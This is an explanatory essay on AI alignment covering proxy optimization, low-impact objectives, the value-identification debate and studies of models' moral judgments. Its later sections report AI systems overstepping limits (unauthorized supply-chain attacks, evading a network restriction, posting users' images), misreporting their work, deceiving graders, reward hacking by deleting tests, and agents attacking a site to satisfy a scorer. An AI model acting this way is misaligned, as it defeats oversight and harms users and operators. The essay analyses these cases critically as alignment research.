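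A simple example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose answers vary independently in accuracy, a, and in showiness, b, each with a standard deviation of 1, and people care only about accuracy. A reward model estimates the value of an answer as a + b, but its data would fit any weight on showiness from 0 to 2. Picking the answer with the highest estimate out of 100 gives an average accuracy of about 1.8, because the estimate rewards showiness as much as accuracy. A pessimistic AI instead uses whichever weight gives each answer the lowest value. An answer with above-average showiness then gets no credit for it, and one with below-average showiness loses 2 points for each unit below the average. The AI's choice has an average accuracy of more than 2.2, compared with 2.5 for the most accurate of the 100 answers.

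Pessimism works here because the reward model's range of weights includes the right one. If the range were wrongly narrowed to between 0.9 and 1.1, pessimism would change almost nothing, and the AI would again favor options the model overrates, because even their lowest estimates would be too high. Even when the estimates are right, pessimism makes the AI pass over good options just because they are unfamiliar.

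### Low-impact objectives

An AI might also do less harm if it had a reason to change as little as possible. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that compares what would happen if the AI carried out its plan with what would happen if it did nothing. The AI predicts a list of important features of the world in each case, such as the state of the economy, and loses points in proportion to the difference:

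score of a plan − λ · (distance between the two predictions)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance could be the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one prediction into the other. The penalty discourages large changes in the listed features, including harmful ones that nobody thought to forbid, but not changes in features the list leaves out.

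The main problem with penalizing impact is that people often want large effects. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for building a house for a homeless family. Building it counts as 1 unit of impact, and the changes in the family's life from living there count as 5. If each unit of impact subtracts 1 point (λ = 1), the AI scores 10 − 6 = 4 if the family moves in, but 10 − 1 = 9 if it builds the house and keeps the family out.

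Taylor and colleagues suggest not penalizing the effects that result from achieving the goal. The family's new life results from having a finished house, so the AI would not be penalized for it, but it would still be penalized for stripping the neighbors' houses for materials. However, if the house later collapses because of a bad design, that also results from finishing it, so the AI would have no reason to prevent the collapse. They therefore also want the AI to ask its operators about the effects it predicts.

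An AI that maximizes a low-impact score is still a maximizer. Taylor and colleagues imagine one that uses every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing its work. Low-impact objectives and limits on search would work better together, because a limited search is less likely to find a loophole in the definition of impact.

### Does a good agent have to search for high scores?

All these proposals assume that an AI with an imperfect goal will search for whatever scores highest unless something stops it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects that assumption in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022). He argues that the danger comes from designs in which one part of the AI proposes plans and is motivated only to get a high grade from another part.

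Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, as "value-child" does, or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard, as "evaluation-child" does. Evaluation-child benefits from any trick that would make his mother think well of him, while value-child has no use for such a trick because it wouldn't get any work done. When value-child notices that talking about a video game with his friends will distract him in mathematics class, he makes an excuse and leaves. His concern for work affects which problems he notices and which few plans he thinks of, and he never ranks all possible plans by how hard-working they seem.

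Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against the AI it grades. He argues that an AI's values don't have to be that secure if they guide its search for plans rather than provide a score the search tries to maximize. For example, he expects that a person who loves pink diamonds and a person who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that an AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making would not.

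In another essay from 2022, Turner uses a raffle to show how choosing whatever looks best can go wrong. The winner can choose a book worth 10 or one of many widgets worth 1 each. The error in the winner's estimate has a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. With 10 widgets, a winner who takes the option with the highest estimate gets a widget about 13 percent of the time. This rises to about 68 percent with 100 widgets and more than 99 percent with 1,000.

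Turner accepts this arithmetic but answers that a sensible agent would know the procedure is bad and wouldn't use it. A comment on his earlier essay *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* explains how this could work. An agent can consider what would happen if it chose plans by a certain method, as well as what would happen if it carried out a certain plan. In the raffle with 1,000 widgets, taking whatever looks best yields about 1 on average, while just taking the book yields 10, so an agent that compared the two methods would take the book.

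Turner also offers his brother as a counterexample to the claim that imperfect values always lead to disaster under strong optimization. His brother's care for him is presumably imperfect, yet Turner thinks a future ruled by a superintelligent version of his brother would contain a lot that Turner values. Turner has since called his presentation in this essay "somewhat confused". The example is also weak evidence, because nobody has watched a person become superintelligent, and people are not always right about how they would use great power. Carlsmith makes a similar point, that differences in people's values don't make each person's ideal future worthless to everyone else.

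### Selection without a wish to cheat

The raffle also suggests a reply to Turner. The winner wants the best prize and has no wish to be fooled, but still picks a widget 68 percent of the time when there are 100 of them. The Optimizer's Curse affects anyone who compares many options using unreliable estimates, whatever their motives. Value-child would be vulnerable too if he chose among a hundred ways of studying by how much each felt like hard work.

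Rejecting the method lets an agent avoid this only if the agent knows which estimates are unreliable. The raffle winner would have no reason to prefer the book without knowing that widgets are hard to judge, and a winner who did know could correct the estimates directly. Turner's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that an AI must look for flaws in its own values, and weaker against flaws that the AI doesn't suspect. Turner acknowledges that value-child can be fooled, for example if someone who wanted him to work less controlled what he saw. But Turner claims that value-child would run into fewer such situations because he wouldn't go looking for them.

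How many he ran into would depend on how widely he had to search. One commenter on *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* can't think of a reinforcement learning design that could plausibly scale to a very capable agent without searching over plans, but makes an exception for language models because they have no planning module. That distinction has since become less clear, because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning to reason about a task and carry it out in many steps. These agents usually write out a few plans instead of ranking every possible one, which fits Turner's picture. But they can also try thousands of approaches to a hard problem and select among them, even though no part of the program searches over all plans.

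Training is also a form of selection, because it reinforces whatever gets a high grade. Turner correctly distinguishes an agent that wants high grades from one trained with grades, since the second may come to care about something else. But if tricking the evaluator sometimes gets a higher grade than honest work, training will favor evaluation-child in those cases, or at least a value-child with some bad habits. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper, such as a reward model, if the helper directly supplies its training signal than if the helper only checks the finished system.

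Even so, Turner's design would make the evaluator's job easier if developers could achieve it, because the evaluator would only have to be right about what the AI does in training. If the finished AI seeks high evaluations, the evaluator has to be right about every plan the AI will ever think of, including those it thinks of after becoming more capable than the people who built it.

Experiments could help settle the disagreement. Taylor and colleagues suggested building versions of classic video games that contain glitches a player could exploit, then looking for systems that score well without using them. Researchers could train an agent on games without glitches, then give it one with a glitch, tell it how the glitch works and let it consider more and more plans. If the agent left the glitch alone and its play kept improving by a separate measure, that would support Turner's view. His critics'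 view would gain support if the agent played worse as it considered more plans, especially if it showed no sign of pursuing the score for its own sake.

The evidence so far is mixed. In best-of-n experiments, the gold score eventually falls even though the language model never changes and has no reason to trick anyone, so selection alone can cause the drop. But that selection happens outside the model, which can't decide to stop comparing answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could have stopped, but they kept looking for a way to satisfy the scorer. They behaved like evaluation-child, but their training had rewarded passing tests, so the attack doesn't show whether different training could have produced value-child.

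## Have language models already solved the problem?

Language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, without anyone writing them a utility function. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that this should make people more optimistic about value identification. He discusses OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant rather than what they literally said.

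Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from identifying them. An AI that only understood them might lie or stay silent, in which case nobody could use what it knew. He uses "identifying" to mean having a function that people can consult about any outcome and whose judgments are about as good as an ordinary person's. GPT-4 already answered questions about whether outcomes were good, openly and in words. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to show a more capable model an outcome, ask whether the outcome was good, and use the model's answers as an adequate "human value function".

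He argues that MIRI expected two things to be hard, specifying such a function and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first has turned out to be easier than MIRI thought. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that value identification is completely solved. A year later he restated the argument in terms of behavior. He wrote that around 2015 many people in AI safety expected an AI to follow a slightly flawed goal rigidly to an extreme, but that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended.

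### Replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting human judgments. He had expected it to be hard to get values into an AI's preferences, and the complexity of value makes this harder because there is more to get right. He compared progress in prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well use them but would be no closer to working. The comparison depends on the assumption that the rest of the problem is close to impossible, which optimists dispute.

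In the discussion below Barnett's post, a reader suggested that language models make the target much shorter to specify, because a programmer could write one line of code telling the AI to ask a language model what is good instead of writing out everything people value. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate version of his argument. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that one line of code could also tell the AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up. People have always been able to judge outcomes, and this alone never solved the problem. Other readers objected that a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could examine every step of a plan. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the model's judgments more accurate for outcomes unlike any that people have judged.

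Yudkowsky also pointed out that the function has to run on something physical, such as a computer or a person pressing a button, and an AI that wanted high scores could try to take control of it. Barnett was more hopeful, because judging a plan is generally easier than making one, and developers can use other AI tools to monitor the system they are training.

Soares replied that the hard part is finding concepts that are still good after a superintelligent system has strongly optimized for them, and he doubts that ordinary people can name such concepts directly. He doesn't think the hard part is knowing to call an ambulance when a friend is in labor and the car has a flat tire. If he is right, a model that matched people's answers to moral dilemmas would not be enough. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said he didn't expect upcoming models trained only on text from before 1990 to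 invent an indirect standard like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He conceded that this would test the relevant ability only loosely.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "human values" to mean either the judgments people make now or the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. Researchers can compare a model's answers with current judgments, but not with those conclusions, because nobody knows what they would be. Barnett means current judgments, and he thinks a system that judged as well as people do would already meet the standard implied by MIRI's early essays.

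### What the older texts support

The oldest important text in the dispute is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In it, someone's mother is trapped in a burning building, and they try to save her with an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a specified outcome more likely. The device doesn't understand English, so its owner sets it to increase the mother's distance from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

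In May 2024 he added a note saying that the essay is about how complicated an AI's goals would need to be, and that he never meant it to show that an AI couldn't understand people. The story fits this, since the pump understands nothing. But it also supports Barnett's view, because the rescue fails when the owner can't put ordinary judgments about rescues into a form the machine can use, and a language model can now supply many of those judgments in a usable form.

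MIRI's technical writing also supports both sides. Soares wrote in his paper on value learning that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them, which is what MIRI says it always believed. But he also warned there that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk that Barnett quotes, Soares told the story of the flooded cauldron and said that the first difficulty was an objective that left out things its author cared about. He expected most of the critical work to be in designing a good process for learning values and making sure the AI actually optimized the result.

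Bensinger says the cauldron example was meant to show how hard it is to define even a small task so that maximizing success doesn't cause serious harm. He says it was never meant to show an AI misunderstanding the word "fill". That reading fits the patches in Yudkowsky's version, which fail because of what the agent maximizes.

The strongest support for Barnett is about timing. Bensinger wrote in 2013 that a superintelligent system would understand what its programmers had meant, but that they would have to choose its goals much earlier, when it was still too simple to help. He also expected it to be hard to set up training that rewards a machine for giving better answers to ethical dilemmas. He has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early. Developers can now get help describing their goals from systems that are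 far from superintelligent, which weakens this part of the old argument.

Barnett's standard is still lower than the one he quotes from Arbital, which requires a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. A language model judges whatever description somebody gives it. In ARC's example of the vault, a model that read "the camera shows the diamond in its place" might correctly judge the described outcome to be good even though a thief had stolen the diamond.

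### How closely do models match people's moral judgments?

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on 500 short cases about everyday wrongs, excuses, fairness, welfare and character. Three people judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all of which now have successors, matched the majority's verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time.

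Pairs of people agreed with each other 88 percent of the time, but this isn't directly comparable with the models' figures, which measure agreement with a majority. If three people give yes-or-no verdicts and each pair agrees 88 percent of the time, then each person agrees with the majority about 94 percent of the time. That somewhat overstates human agreement, since each person's own vote helps to form the majority. The models were therefore close to human agreement but probably a little below it. Claude did worst on fairness, at 82 percent, while ChatGPT and Gemini did worst on character, at 84 and 85 percent.

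A person and a model can agree on a verdict for different reasons. Both might call an act wrong, the person because it breaks a promise and the model because it is disrespectful. Machidon and colleagues therefore also asked for reasons from a fixed list. The first row of the table gives the overlap between two sets of chosen principles, calculated as the number both sides chose divided by the number at least one side chose. The other rows give the share of cases where two judges picked the same reason.

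| Reasons compared | Between people | Between frontier models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that make an act wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why a treatment is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The models resembled each other more than they resembled people. But people also disagreed a lot with each other about reasons, so the extra disagreement between people and models is modest. The last column also includes smaller, weaker models. Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

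Majority verdicts also leave out how divided people are. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticizes an earlier study for keeping only cases with a clear majority, which excluded the more ambiguous ones. That study had found language models better than people at recognizing moral values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) instead asks a model about the same dilemma many times and compares how often it approves with how many people approve. If 60 percent of people find an act acceptable and the model approves 95 percent of the time, the gap is 35 percentage points. The models came close to people's judgments when people largely agreed, but did much worse when people were divided.

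Models' answers can also change for reasons that seem irrelevant. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) had models rate how acceptable acts were on a scale from 1 to 7, with and without added emotional context. In cases about fairness, positive emotions raised the ratings and negative emotions lowered them, with larger shifts in smaller models. Four people who rated 100 situations did not show the same pattern, though that is too few to establish how people in general would respond. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that researchers can read moral concepts from a model's internal activity. It also cites evidence that models' judgments about specific cases sometimes conflict with the principles they endorse, and that their justifications change depending on who seems to be asking.

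All this is good evidence that models know a lot about ordinary human judgments, but none of these comparisons involved a search for cases where a model would be badly wrong. Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges did, and in them a small model learned to write deceptive text that earned high grades from much stronger judges. Those judges were grading general answers, not moral choices, but Barnett's value function would be the same kind of judge.

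### Values written in plain language

Developers now describe the behavior they want in ordinary language. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026. In it, the company explains its reasons as well as its rules, and asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight while AI training remains imperfect. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take precedence. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the companies that build on its models, then the user's instructions.

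Developers use such a text to guide training, not as the AI's utility function. In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, a model writes an answer, criticizes it according to a written principle and then revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers. Next, an AI compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and developers use its choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, developers give a model the relevant rules and have it reason about them before answering. They keep the good examples, remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on these edited examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. They then use reinforcement learning, with a judge that can read the rules.

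Both methods depend on a model's knowledge of what the words mean, so they are practical examples of what Barnett had in mind. They also share the weakness of other proxies, because training rewards what the judge rates as compliant, which may differ from what the people who wrote the text wanted.

Models follow these texts imperfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research taught OpenAI's o3 a set of principles against acting covertly. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across tests that differed from the training. But the model also became more likely to recognize that it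 was being tested, and the study found that this recognition reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

Written values may help with a problem that Yudkowsky raised in his reply to Barnett. He would want a superintelligent system to have properties such as corrigibility and low impact, rather than a model's picture of everyday morality. He said these properties are missing from the training data because people don't have those values. A reader answered that people do write about these ideas, so a model can learn them from text. Anthropic's constitution supports the reader, since it describes a form of corrigibility in ordinary words. It doesn't show whether training on that description produces an AI that stays corrigible under pressure.

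### When conduct departs from stated limits

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work.

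This looks more like a failure of motivation than of knowledge, because a model this capable presumably knows that users want accurate reports and that permission for one task isn't permission for another. But the published accounts don't describe its reasoning in particular tests. Some inaccurate reports may have been honest mistakes, and the model may sometimes have misjudged what it was authorized to do.

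The evidence is clearer for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorized attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, the instructions put anything not listed out of scope. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

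In those runs the model knew the limit well enough to state it, but that knowledge did not control what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares had emphasized this gap between knowing a limit and acting on it. AISI cautions that OpenAI's standard safeguards were switched off and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. An agent that believes nobody can be hurt might reason that the limit doesn't apply. Even so, a developer couldn't rely on limits that an agent sets aside whenever it judges an action harmless, because that judgment may be wrong.

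Training for persistence may be part of the explanation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. A model could understand both aims but still learn to favor the one that training rewarded more reliably. This is a hypothesis, since OpenAI had not yet identified the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for future versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior.

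Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on September 20, when an internal research model in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The incident shows that the restriction wasn't robust, but without the model's reasoning, it is weaker evidence about motivation. Ignorance may explain other cases better. OpenAI found more than 50 instances of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites, and an agent could do that because it treated the site as a convenient tool and never considered privacy.

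These incidents don't show how often models exceed their limits in ordinary use. AISI's tests used situations where a violation would be tempting, and newspapers don't report the many tasks that agents complete as instructed. Barnett can be right that models usually do what users mean, and the exceptions can still be serious, particularly when they become more common in agents that work longer with less supervision.

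### Do learned values generalize well?

Some optimists go further than Barnett and argue that ordinary training tends to produce good values as well as knowledge of them. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison between training an AI and evolution. Yudkowsky uses people's taste for ice cream as an example of evolution producing an unintended preference. Pope answers that people came to like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding. He argues that an AI would likewise acquire a bad preference mainly by being rewarded for bad behavior, so he advises, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

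In 2023, Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, made the related argument that developers have far more control over a neural network than parents or evolution ever had over a brain, because they can read and change every number in the network. Yet, she argued, the brain's fairly crude reward system gives most people attachments to their families and some concern for others. She and Pope have also argued that moral judgments appear throughout the text that models learn from and are simpler than many advanced skills, so a model should learn them before it can deceive its developers.

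A reader of Barnett's post objected that access to a network's numbers is different from understanding them. This weakens Belrose's argument but doesn't defeat it. Training can change behavior without anyone understanding the numbers, though it still has to change the right thing.

Bensinger gives a reason to doubt that it does. An AI with false beliefs makes mistakes in many kinds of task, so training for capability tends to correct them, but a wrong goal may not cause any mistakes. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, but training produces one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and which believes that making diamonds will help it do so. It would make diamonds just as well as an AI with the intended goal, so training scores would not distinguish the two.

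Another reader replied that developers choose the rewards, so training can correct bad conduct as readily as false beliefs. A model could first learn never to lie and later, as the feedback became more detailed, learn the exceptions people accept. This is a good answer for conduct developers can observe and judge correctly, but it doesn't help when an AI that cares about honesty and one that cares about approval would earn the same rewards, or when the developers' own judgments are wrong.

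Greater knowledge doesn't necessarily favor the intended goal either. As a model's understanding of the world improves, human values become easier to specify using its concepts, but so do other goals. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the probability that training produces it. If human values take 30 bits and "whatever the graders approve of" takes 20, the second is about 1,000 times as likely. If better understanding cuts the lengths to 15 and 5, the ratio stays the same. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether training works this way, but the example shows why better answers about ethics don't by themselves make good motivation more likely.

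This is the strongest answer to the optimists, but it shows only that training might produce the wrong goal. Experiments suggest that the outcome depends on details developers can influence. In Anthropic's work on reward hacking, models that learned to cheat were much less likely to misbehave in other ways if their instructions described cheating as acceptable. Good or bad behavior learned in one setting can therefore spread to others, and how the model interprets the behavior seems to matter.

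Readers of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagree about what newer models show. One points out that current coding models delete tests to get a passing result less often than earlier ones did, which suggests that developers can shift a model's aim from appearing to succeed to actually succeeding. Another thinks frontier models still seek apparent success, and says no known method reliably makes a model care about the world itself instead of the evidence it receives. If the first reader is right, models should become more honest about unfinished work even when nobody can check it. GPT-6.1 Astra got better at finishing tasks but became less accurate about its own work. That is evidence against steady progress in honesty, though one model that its developer declined to release can't settle the question.
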